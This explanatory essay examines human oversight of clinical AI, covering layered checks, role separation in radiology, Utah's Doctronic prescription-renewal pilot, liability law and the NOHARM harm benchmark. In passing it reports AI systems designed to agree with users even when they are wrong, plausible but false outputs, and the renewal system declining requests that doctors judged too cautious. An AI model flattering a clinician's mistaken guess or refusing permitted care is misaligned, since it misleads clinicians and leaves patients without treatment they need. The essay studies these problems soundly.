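In *Community perspectives on health AI*, members of the public wanted patients and human clinicians to make such decisions, and one said the patient or a representative should always have the last word. Physicians interviewed for *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* wanted a human in the loop partly so that patients' values and circumstances would continue to guide care. They also wanted to protect their own professional autonomy.

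More capable models could help here. A model that can explain each option three times might learn more about Mrs Keller's wishes than a doctor with ten minutes to spare, but it still couldn't work out her choice from her test results. This is a reason to keep patients in charge, though it doesn't show that a doctor has to approve every recommendation they receive.

### Decisions with no verified answer

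Treatment decisions are harder to judge than diagnoses, partly because nobody sees what the alternative would have done. If a patient recovers on one anticoagulant, her doctors don't learn how she would have done on another. If she bleeds, their choice may still have been right given what they knew.

Developers can instead ask experts to rate the model's plans, but that teaches the model what experts prefer, including any habits that don't help patients. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar problem in law, where sorting requests by legal area has clear right answers but preparing a court filing doesn't, and reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. They suspect that the tasks that are easiest to measure are the least like real professional work.

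Handler reports that when a test required reasoning under uncertainty, the models' results resembled those of medical students more than those of experienced doctors, and that in ambiguous cases the models often settled firmly on one answer. She notes that newer models have overtaken many of those in the reviewed studies.

More computation can't produce outcomes that nobody observed, although a model could learn from large collections of patient records and from clinical trials. Trials take time and need many participants when the outcome is rare. According to Angus and colleagues, researchers had to enrol more than 400,000 people to test whether software could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from smartwatch data. These limits may slow progress in treatment planning, but doctors learn from the same incomplete feedback, so they won't necessarily stay ahead of the models.

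### Patients and practice that change

A system can work well where its developers tested it and fail elsewhere. The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the failure partly to the tool's use of antibiotic prescriptions, which doctors write once they suspect sepsis. That information made the tests too easy, and it wasn't available when a hospital needed an early warning.

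Toma and Yusupov cite similar failures in medical imaging. Pneumonia detectors learned to recognise features of particular hospitals instead of signs of the disease. A review of image-reading systems found that most did at least somewhat worse on data from outside the place where they were developed. Software trained on patients of mixed ages can mistake healthy children's wrists for abnormal ones, because children's bones still have growth plates, the soft areas where bone lengthens.

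These were narrow systems, and a general-purpose model with much broader training may depend less on the quirks of one hospital. It can also learn about a new drug faster than a doctor who trained 30 years ago. But a hospital still has to find out whether the model works for its own patients and keeps working as treatments change or the developer replaces the model. Angus and colleagues quote Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration, who said he didn't believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Better models wouldn't remove that problem, and frequent new versions could make it harder.

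### Errors that read like correct answers

A language model can explain a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one, so its errors can be harder to spot than an impossible reading from a faulty thermometer. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital doctors, lists plausible but false output among the limitations that a model's speed and confidence can obscure. In Mrs Keller's case, a persuasive account of a COPD flare-up might correctly mention her lung disease, age and breathlessness and still lead to the wrong treatment.

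In an excerpt in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair to make a doctor the safeguard when the AI sounds human and has been right the last 20 times. If the next answer is wrong, the patient will sue the doctor.

Better models could make this problem worse. They would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot, and automation bias could grow. A model that flagged uncertain answers would help if it reliably flagged its errors.

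### Layers of checks

Medicine already depends on fallible tests and people. If red blood cells burst while a nurse is taking a sample, the laboratory may report a dangerously high potassium level in a healthy patient, so doctors often repeat a test when the result surprises them. Laboratories regularly measure samples of known content to check whether a machine's readings have drifted. A junior doctor may write the first plan for Mrs Keller, but a senior doctor reviews it, a pharmacist checks the dose, and the nurse who gives the drug can question it. Supervisors let trainees do more alone as they prove competent.

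People who want to organise care around imperfect AI would treat a model much as medicine treats a blood test or a trainee. Angus and colleagues think the most flexible AI tools resemble health professionals more than medical devices, and mention the idea that American states might one day license AI agents as "digital physicians". The comparison with tests and trainees has limits, because a model's failures are usually less well understood than a blood test's, and a company's update can change a model more suddenly than a trainee would change.

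How much protection two checks give depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose a model makes 1,000 dangerous errors and each check misses 10% of them. The first check lets 100 through. If the second check's misses are independent of the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of the original errors reach patients. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, the second one catches none of the 100, and 10% reach patients. In general:

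share of errors that get through = share the first check misses × share of those that the second also misses

If the first check misses 10% of errors and the second misses 40% of those, 4% of all errors get through. Less than 1% get through if the second check catches more than 90% of what the first missed.

Two checks that rely on the same information will often fail together. If the model decides Mrs Keller has a COPD flare-up, a doctor who reads the same notes may agree, and so may a second model. A physiotherapist who helps her out of bed might notice her calf hurts. A pharmacist who asks about her tablets would find out she had stopped taking them. A check by someone with new information can therefore be more useful than another expert opinion on the same file.

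The order of the checks also matters. On a Stanford Medicine podcast, Chen discussed how designers build AI systems to agree with users, even when the users are wrong. If a doctor tells such a system that she suspects COPD and it agrees, she may think she has two opinions when she has only one. The same problem can arise if she reads the model's diagnosis before forming her own, because her opinion may then follow the model's.

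Using different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Toma and Yusupov describe a test in which five leading models read one CT scan of a patient's head. One mistook a stroke caused by a blocked vessel for bleeding, which needs very different treatment, and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. When each model then graded all five answers, they disagreed about what the scan showed. A hospital could treat such disagreement as a reason to call a radiologist, but it couldn't rely on any one model to settle it. A test on one scan is weak evidence of how often this happens.

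Improving the model and adding checks can work together. If a new model makes half as many dangerous errors and the checks still miss 1% of them, half as many errors reach patients. But if the remaining errors are subtler and the checks miss 2% of them, the same number reach patients as before.

### Replies from the scaling side

Optimists can fairly point out that several of these limits, such as missing facts and poor feedback, also apply to doctors, so the limits don't prove that a model must be worse than a doctor. But this doesn't show that checks are unnecessary, because hospitals check doctors too.

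A second reply is that checks take time and create new errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 treatment plans, 20 of them dangerous, and each of two independent checks wrongly stops 5% of the sound plans. Together the checks would stop about 96 of the 980 sound plans, nearly five for every dangerous one. Some patients would then wait longer for treatment they needed.

False alarms can also come from the AI. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and judges it harmless, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the warning could lead to unnecessary and harmful care. To reject it, the doctor has to justify the decision, reassure the patient, and take the risk that the tool was right.

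*Societal Innovation*, a commentary on the website of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, goes further, claiming that once AI alone consistently outperforms people, having people correct its errors is likely to make the results worse, and that the gap between models and doctors will probably widen. Medical Economics compares this prospect with chess, where teams of people and computers once had an advantage, but AI alone had overtaken the best of them by 2017. However, a chess position contains every fact the program needs, and the rules determine who has won. Medical Economics also notes that most of the evidence for AI working alone in medicine comes from simulated exams, not real patients.

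Topol accepts the optimists' point that published tests describe outdated models, but he says it can give enthusiasts an excuse. He argues that if a newer model does better, its supporters should test it and publish the results quickly.

The most serious reply concerns patients waiting for care. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) reports that an acid reflux specialist's patients waited up to six months for an appointment before the specialist began passing some of the work to AI. Even proven tools can take years to reach patients. Topol counts 44 randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy. Together they show that AI helps doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, but it still isn't part of standard practice.

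Those trials tested narrow image-reading tools, so they can't justify skipping trials of general-purpose models. They do show that caution has drawbacks, and how serious these are depends on the alternative. If a doctor's review protects two patients in 1,000 from serious harm, but five in 1,000 get seriously worse while they wait for the doctor, the review does more harm than good. On a ward where the doctor can answer within minutes, the same review would be worth having.

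## The case for giving some tasks to the machine alone

Having a doctor check each answer causes delay, and in some routine work the check may also catch very little. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), American primary care practices often renew long-term prescriptions by collecting requests in a queue, which a covering doctor approves with only a limited look at each patient's recent tests and symptoms. If a practice added an AI system at the start of this process and kept the doctor's signature at the end, patients would still wait for the signature, and it might protect few of them.

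A doctor's check can also make the result worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, told Radiology Today that radiologists who read images with AI assistance sometimes defer to it too much, which is automation bias, and sometimes dismiss findings it got right, which he calls "automation neglect". In some trials, the model alone outscored the doctors it was assisting. People who hold the third view conclude that whole tasks, or whole classes of patient, should go to either the doctor or the machine, instead of having both work on the same case.

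### Dividing the work in radiology

Rajpurkar and Topol set out this proposal, which they call role separation, in *Beyond Assistance*, a 2025 editorial in *Radiology* that describes three arrangements. In Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), Rajpurkar says the field is "stuck between distrust and dependence".

In an **AI-first** arrangement, the system prepares the case and the radiologist interprets it. For example, before a radiologist opens Mrs Keller's chest scan, software could search her record and put the date of her hip operation, her prescriptions and her earlier scans on one page. The radiologist would then read the images without seeing a machine's diagnosis.

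In the doctor-first approach, the radiologist reads the scan and decides what it shows, and the system does the work that follows. It might turn her dictated findings into a full report, or book a six-month follow-up scan for a patient with a small spot on the lung.

In case allocation, software sorts cases by how complex and how clear they are. AI then handles some, radiologists take others, and the two share the rest, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*. A hospital might let the system report plainly normal chest X-rays from healthy job applicants and send every patient who has just had surgery to a radiologist.

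Only case allocation removes the doctor from a case. The other two arrangements still carry risks because an error at one stage passes to the next. If the software leaves the hip operation off Mrs Keller's summary, the radiologist has less reason to look hard for a clot. Case allocation, by contrast, is safe only if the system can tell which cases to pass to a doctor.

The editorial presents an argument rather than trial results, and it does not claim that current systems can take over. Rajpurkar is waiting for general medical systems that can handle the same range of tasks as a senior trainee, and he said "We're not there yet" in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

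AI already does some narrower tasks alone. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes, and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows clinics to use it without a physician reading the image. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that more than 700 radiology models have FDA clearance, but that only a few AI products are allowed to work this way.

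### How Utah's system renews prescriptions

The best-known live test of a conversational system began in Utah in January 2026. Doctronic, a New York company, offers an AI system that interviews patients and renews prescriptions their doctors have already written. Utah normally requires a licensed prescriber to renew a prescription, but a 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend some rules for companies that test AI under its supervision. Doctronic's exemption runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once.

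The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists about 190 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, depression and asthma. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, such as an opioid painkiller. The list also leaves out injected drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

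A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name and dose, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. It asks the patient why they take the drug, whether it works, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also checks their other medicines for harmful combinations. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software sends it to the patient's pharmacy, marked as the work of an AI system.

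The system must send a case to a doctor if the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the patient may be having complications from the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one.

Doctors' involvement shrinks in stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews the prescription after it goes out. From then on, doctors monitor the system by reviewing 5–10% of renewals each month.

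Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a first stage in which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. This is stricter than the contract, under which the first stage covers 250 patients in total. If each patient renewed one drug and the requests were spread evenly over the list, doctors would see between one and two renewals of each drug before the system began issuing prescriptions without prior approval.

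### What a renewal can hide

Apixaban, an anticoagulant that doctors prescribe for clots like Mrs Keller's, is on Doctronic's list. Suppose she lives in Utah, her doctors prescribe it, and three months later she asks for a refill. She has the right bottle, takes the right dose and feels well. But when surgery causes a clot, doctors often stop the anticoagulant after about three months, because the risk of another clot has fallen and the risk of bleeding has not. Renewing her prescription therefore means deciding that she still needs treatment.

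The American College of Physicians objected to the pilot partly for this reason. It wrote to the state's medical licensing board that renewals are often more complex than they look and may require reviewing symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses and the goals of treatment. A request for more tablets can also give a doctor a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

Doctronic doesn't need the patient's full medical record, which makes the problem harder. A dispensing record shows which drugs a pharmacy supplied, but not the patient's kidney function or a hospital's note that she should stop taking one of those drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out in its May 2026 memorandum that many human prescribers also lack the full record. Pharmacists in most American states, including Utah, can supply an emergency refill from the dispensing history alone.

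The same memorandum also contains the best reply to that defence. An emergency doctor who lacks the record can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Doctronic's system has only a text conversation to go on, and it handles long-term illness, where changes over time matter most. The state argues that its list leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, and the memorandum lists kidney tests for metformin and thyroid tests among the useful contents of a full record.

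The office considered requiring either access to the patient's record or a free video appointment with a Doctronic clinician for every renewal. It decided against this because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the rule might exclude the people who needed the service most. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic urge patients to choose one of the two options and document the reason if they refuse.

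It also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs, including taking flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms, off the list. Before each renewal of apixaban, the system would ask about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, planned procedures and new painkillers, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. A doctor would also see the patient at about day 90 to test her kidneys and decide whether she still needs the drug. That appointment would come at the right time for Mrs Keller, but it means the machine would no longer be renewing this drug alone.

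### The first five months

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The system declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases, and doctors thought it was too cautious in 31% of those.

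For every 1,000 requests, these percentages would mean 720 recommended renewals. The first doctor would question about 65 of them, and neither doctor would approve about 22 of them. Another 87 patients would wait for a doctor unnecessarily.

The review method behind the 97% figure favored the system. The second doctor saw only the renewals the first had questioned, so this second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a fact it had failed to ask about. But a request for more information doesn't mean the renewal was dangerous. The state has begun an independent review.

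About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incident. It said that disagreements between the system and its doctors ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some weaknesses, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages.

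The five-month results from Utah come entirely from the first stage, in which a doctor had to approve every prescription renewal. They measure only how often doctors agree with the system, so they can't show what happens to patients when no doctor checks its decisions. Some coverage nonetheless gives the impression that the system already works alone. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, for instance, says that Utah lets it renew prescriptions "without human oversight".

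Doctronic's most quoted figure is even weaker evidence. The company says its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of cases, but this figure comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, not renewals. The system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of those consultations.

### What the law allows

American law favours software that a doctor can check. Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from medical information such as the patient's record and published guidelines. It must advise a health professional, not a patient. It must show the basis for its advice, so that the professional can review that basis independently and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

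The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions in January 2026, in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. In the 2022 version, the agency expected software to offer a list of options. It now doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This helps companies whose products advise doctors but does little for role separation, because a system that acts without a health professional still falls outside the exemption.

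Utah can suspend its own laws but not federal ones. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law technically lets an AI program handle prescriptions, and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah. The FDA could change its mind, so Doctronic's legal position is less secure under federal law than under Utah law.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system works. Article 14 doesn't require a doctor to approve every output of a medical system, so a human on the loop could satisfy it for some tasks.

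This duty does not apply to hospitals yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. Systems that sort emergency patients by urgency are in a different category, and the rules for them apply from 2 December 2027. Europe's existing rules for medical devices apply in the meantime.

### Who pays for a mistake

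Under American malpractice law, a doctor advised by an AI system must generally still act as a reasonably competent colleague would. Suppose a system attributes Mrs Keller's breathlessness to COPD, the doctor agrees, and the clot kills her. If a competent colleague would have considered an embolism after hip surgery, the doctor can't escape liability just by blaming the software. A doctor who overrules a system that suggests an embolism may still have a defence if her decision met the usual standard of care, but the patient's family could use the recorded warning against her.

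These rules give doctors a reason to follow normal practice even when the system correctly recommends something unusual. That could change once most doctors use such systems, because courts might then consider it careless to ignore a good one. Patients may also sue the hospital or the developer, though American courts have decided few such cases. In Europe, a new directive on defective products expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

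When no doctor makes the decision, it is harder to say who is at fault. Michelle Mello, the Stanford legal scholar who questioned whether doctors could be a fair safeguard, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is unclear whether the company behind an AI system takes on the prescriber's responsibility. She says courts haven't settled the question, mostly because no one has brought it before them.

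Doctronic says it has accepted that responsibility. It has bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI, and its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK, "we will take the risk." But state officials found a statement in the company's terms of service that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and a limit on each claim of $200 or six months of the patient's fees, whichever was greater. They proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the limit to renewals.

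The state's contract preserves patients' right to sue, but the professional licensing division agreed not to discipline doctors who merely lend their names to the AI's renewals. An injured patient might therefore win compensation from the company while no individual is held responsible for the decision.

### Rare harm on a large scale

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on doctors' licences, asked for the pilot's immediate suspension in an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the board's concern only for the first stage, because the later stages are meant to test whether the system can manage without that review.

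A flaw in how the system handles one drug could affect every patient who renews it, and the early reviews are too small to rule out rare errors of this kind. Even with no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level. With none among all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, it could still be about 0.25%.

Supporters reply that audits continue after that. Suppose the system issues 10,000 renewals a month, ten of them dangerous, and doctors review a random 10%. The chance that they review none of the dangerous ones is about 35% in one month and 4% over three months. So within three months they would very probably find at least one, provided they recognised it, but by then 30 patients would have received a dangerous renewal. If doctors reviewed only 5%, the chance of seeing none in three months would be 21%.

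Random sampling therefore finds common errors well but rare ones slowly. Doctors could do better by reviewing more renewals of the drugs that can do the most harm. Doctronic also has a language model review every conversation, which costs little but may miss the same errors as the first model. Pharmacists may be a better safeguard, since some of them know the patient. Once someone finds a flaw, the company can correct it for every patient at once, whereas no hospital can change all its doctors' habits at once.

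### Who gets the machine

The officials' main argument for the pilot is that many people can't easily see a doctor. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. The state also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles such as cost or having no refills left. Faster renewals would remove only some of those obstacles, and they wouldn't help patients who stop because of side effects, as Mrs Keller did.

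The same shortage could make care less equal. Patients with a family doctor would still have that doctor's judgment, while those without one would get the machine and its errors. These patients are also more likely to have gaps in their records, so the system would have the least information about the people who depended on it most. The system might still serve some of them better than current care does, since it works at night and in several languages. Nobody knows yet, because the state has put off measuring effects on different groups until later in the pilot.

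Another reply to the critics is to license AI systems much as a state licenses practitioners, as Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and others have proposed. A system would pass examinations, work under supervision, and then practise alone within a fixed scope, and a regulator could suspend it. Rajpurkar suggests that independent bodies certify such systems. The comparison with a practitioner fails when the developer replaces the underlying model, so a licence would have to specify which changes require a new examination. Suspending a system would also cut off all its patients at once.

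Utah's pilots already resemble such a licence in some respects, and in October 2026 the state announced three more. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes one from Nolla Health, whose AI examines a scan of the patient's face and writes a first prescription for one of eight acne creams and gels. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, although no person writes the prescription.

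| Doctors' review | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne treatment) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Of every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Of a monthly sample | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Mello had warned that approval of one use would quickly lead to others. Utah went from renewals to first prescriptions in nine months, before there were any published results from Doctronic's system working without a doctor's prior approval. But the state chose a low-risk treatment, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and it answered some of its critics. A physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. A second new pilot, from August AI, covers renewals of about 148 drugs. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots,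 outside evaluators* reports that this pilot has clearer rules on liability, better access to medical records and an outside evaluator.

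## Do dangerous errors become rarer as general models improve?

To find out whether scaling makes models safer, researchers have to count dangerous advice as well as correct diagnoses. Wu and colleagues built NOHARM for this purpose, as a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems). They released the first edition in late 2025 and revised versions in June and July 2026.

### How NOHARM scores a treatment plan

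The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient and the specialist answers from the patient's chart without an appointment. Three physicians sampled from 4,356 such consultations from 2023 and 2024 and picked 149 candidates. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten fields, including cardiology, neurology and infectious diseases. The physicians altered details such as ages and laboratory values to hide the patients' identities. In 61% of cases, reviewers also made small changes to the recommendations or added missing facts, so the finished cases are somewhat tidier than the originals.

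The team asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations to build a list of what a doctor or a model might plausibly do in each case. They merged similar suggestions, which reduced the total from 17,278 to 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. The actions are specific, such as ordering a urine culture, starting a named antibiotic at a given dose, or sending the patient to an emergency department.

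Three board-certified physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. A rating of 7 to 9 means the patient needs the action and omitting it could cause mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) harm. A rating of 4 to 6 means the action's value is uncertain. A rating of 1 to 3 means the action is inappropriate, with 1 for the most harmful. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise the team lowered its severity by one level.

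A system under test reads the case and writes a plan in its own words. One Google model picks out each recommended action and matches it to the list, and a second Google model corrects the first one's mistakes. The automatic grades for 1,410 actions matched physicians' judgments about as closely as the physicians' judgments matched one another (a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

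The score gives a mild item a weight of 1, a moderate item 8 and a severe item 24. The team chose these weights because they kept the ranking of systems stable, so they don't mean that a severe error is exactly 24 times as bad as a mild one. Weighted recall, which falls with omissions, is:

weighted recall = weight of the needed actions in the plan ÷ weight of all the needed actions

Suppose the experts listed four needed actions for Mrs Keller. Omitting the CT scan could do severe harm, omitting a review of her medicines could do moderate harm, and omitting a follow-up appointment or advice about exercise could do mild harm. A plan with everything except the scan contains three of the four actions, or 75%, but its weighted recall is (8 + 1 + 1) ÷ (24 + 8 + 1 + 1) = 10/34, or about 29%. A plan with only the scan would score 24/34, or about 71%.

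Weighted precision measures commissions in a similar way, as the share of the plan's total weight that comes from appropriate actions. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. If the plan without the scan contains nothing inappropriate, its precision is 100%, but its F1 is 45%. Adding one moderately harmful drug would lower its precision to 10/18, or 56%, and its F1 to 38%.

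### How often the advice could cause severe harm

In the July edition, the share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst. The highest rate in the June version was 22.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following any system's advice. Being safer than doing nothing is a weak standard, but generalist physicians working without AI also scored well below the leading models on these cases.

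More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wu and colleagues consider them especially dangerous because an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks like a complete one. A doctor who reads a plan for Mrs Keller can question a drug it lists, but she will notice that a scan is missing only if she thinks of it herself.

The grading probably makes omissions look more common than they would be in practice. The software often counts an action as missing if the plan implies it but doesn't state it. Many omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without a reminder. Longer answers covered more of the needed actions, but one of the standard instructions asked for only 200 words. On the other hand, a mistake counts as severe only if all three experts agree, so the severe count leaves out some serious mistakes.

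The percentages describe these 100 cases and not ordinary practice. The cases come from outpatient clinics, and most involve puzzling problems in patients who weren't acutely ill, so they don't show how well a model would handle an emergency like Mrs Keller's. They also don't show what a doctor would have done with the model's advice.

### Newer models on the same cases

Across the whole range of models, better ones make fewer dangerous errors. In the June version, the best models made roughly a third as many potentially severe errors as the worst. In one published example, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction after an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. She had recovered and wanted to continue, and her next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised her doctor to hold the dose, contact her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the grading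 software found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

Progress among the leading models is harder to establish. Wu and colleagues checked how well scores on other benchmarks predicted a model's rate of severe errors, using R², the share of the variation in one measure that another accounts for. The median R² was 0.53 across all the models but only 0.09 among the better half. For the F1 score, the median fell from 0.62 to 0.20. They conclude that safety is no longer closely tied to general ability among the leading models.

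The drop in correlation from 0.53 to 0.09 shows that a hospital can't use general benchmarks to choose the safest of the leading models, but it doesn't show that those models have stopped getting safer. Correlations usually shrink when researchers look only at the top half of a group, because its members differ less and chance explains more of the remaining difference. A test also can't predict much when all the leading models get nearly the same high score.

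The June version also tracks the best score to date, a more direct measure of progress. Models nearly reached the top score on MedQA, a set of questions styled on American medical licensing exams, and improved similarly fast on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract reasoning puzzles. Over the same period, the best NOHARM score rose only modestly. Severe items carry so much weight in that score that a steep fall in dangerous omissions would probably have raised it more.

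Comparing editions of the benchmark doesn't settle whether dangerous errors become rarer as general models improve. According to PPC Land, the best models in the first edition made 12 to 15 severe errors per 100 cases, and the worst made more than 40. ICT&health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) gives the highest rate of potential severe harm in that edition as 22.2% of cases. Both figures can be right, because one case can contain several errors. The 2.9% in the July edition isn't directly comparable with the 12 to 15, because it counts cases instead of errors and the team revised the benchmark between editions. It is also the result for a specialised clinical tool, not a general model. AMBOSS, which sells medical reference and AI products, identifies the tool in *Independent benchmark* (2026) as its own LiSA, with an F1 of 86.15%.

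A benchmark can keep up with new models better than a journal article can. ARISE, the network of Stanford and Harvard researchers behind NOHARM, runs a public leaderboard where developers can submit their systems. According to its instructions, *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, a full run costs roughly $125 to $400 for a large model. In *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026), Doximity's chief medical officer says, without giving scores, that his company's clinical tool beat two newer general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

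If models are tested repeatedly on the same cases, developers may train them on those cases. Wu and colleagues therefore published only 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. To learn what cheating would look like, they built two systems that exploited the published cases. Both scored nearly perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the study showed this pattern.

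Even so, 100 cases are too few to track rare errors. The benchmark has 1,100 tasks, but 1,000 of them are variants of the same cases, and a model that fails one version tends to fail the others. The team puts the correlation between versions at 0.5 to 0.85. After a standard correction for such clustering, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to about 115 to 185 independent cases. With 150 cases, an observed error rate of 3% would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 7%. NOHARM can therefore distinguish a 3% rate from a 25% rate, but it couldn't show that a new model had halved a rate of 3%.

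### Average answers and worst answers

Models from 2026 also score highly on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of realistic health conversations. Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, compared general models with specialised tools on part of the test. They posted a first version of the study in December 2025 (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*), then repeated the work with newer models for the version *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026. The published HealthBench scores were 88.0% for GPT, 79.3% for Gemini and 77.0% for Claude, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

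The 88% isn't comparable with the roughly 40% that OpenAI's best models had reached on HealthBench Hard. The NYU team changed the grading and drew 500 conversations at random from the whole test, not just the hard part, using only those with a single message from the user.

The NYU team turned off the random variation in the general models' answers, so these scores can't be used to extend Singhal's worst-of-*N* comparison of GPT-4o and o3 to the newer models. Turning it off makes a study easier to repeat, but the results don't show how much the answers would vary in normal use.

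NOHARM comes closer to a worst-case test of 2026 models, although it varies the case as well as the answer. For every case, specialists picked ten changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as adding an irrelevant item of medical history. In the June version, scores fell on the altered cases, and weaker models lost proportionally more. In July, Wu and colleagues also recorded each system's worst score as they added more variants. The worst scores fell less for retrieval-based clinical tools than for general models.

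Stronger models are more consistent because irrelevant details mislead them less easily. But a fact that specialists considered irrelevant could still change the leading models' advice, and a doctor who sees only one answer can't tell whether a slightly different note would have led to different advice.

### General models against specialised tools

If serious omissions persist in general models, one remedy is a specialised tool that looks up guidelines before it answers. Published results conflict on whether such tools do better. On NOHARM, the retrieval-based tools outperformed the leading general models. In the NYU team's tests, however, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that answer clinicians' questions from medical sources.

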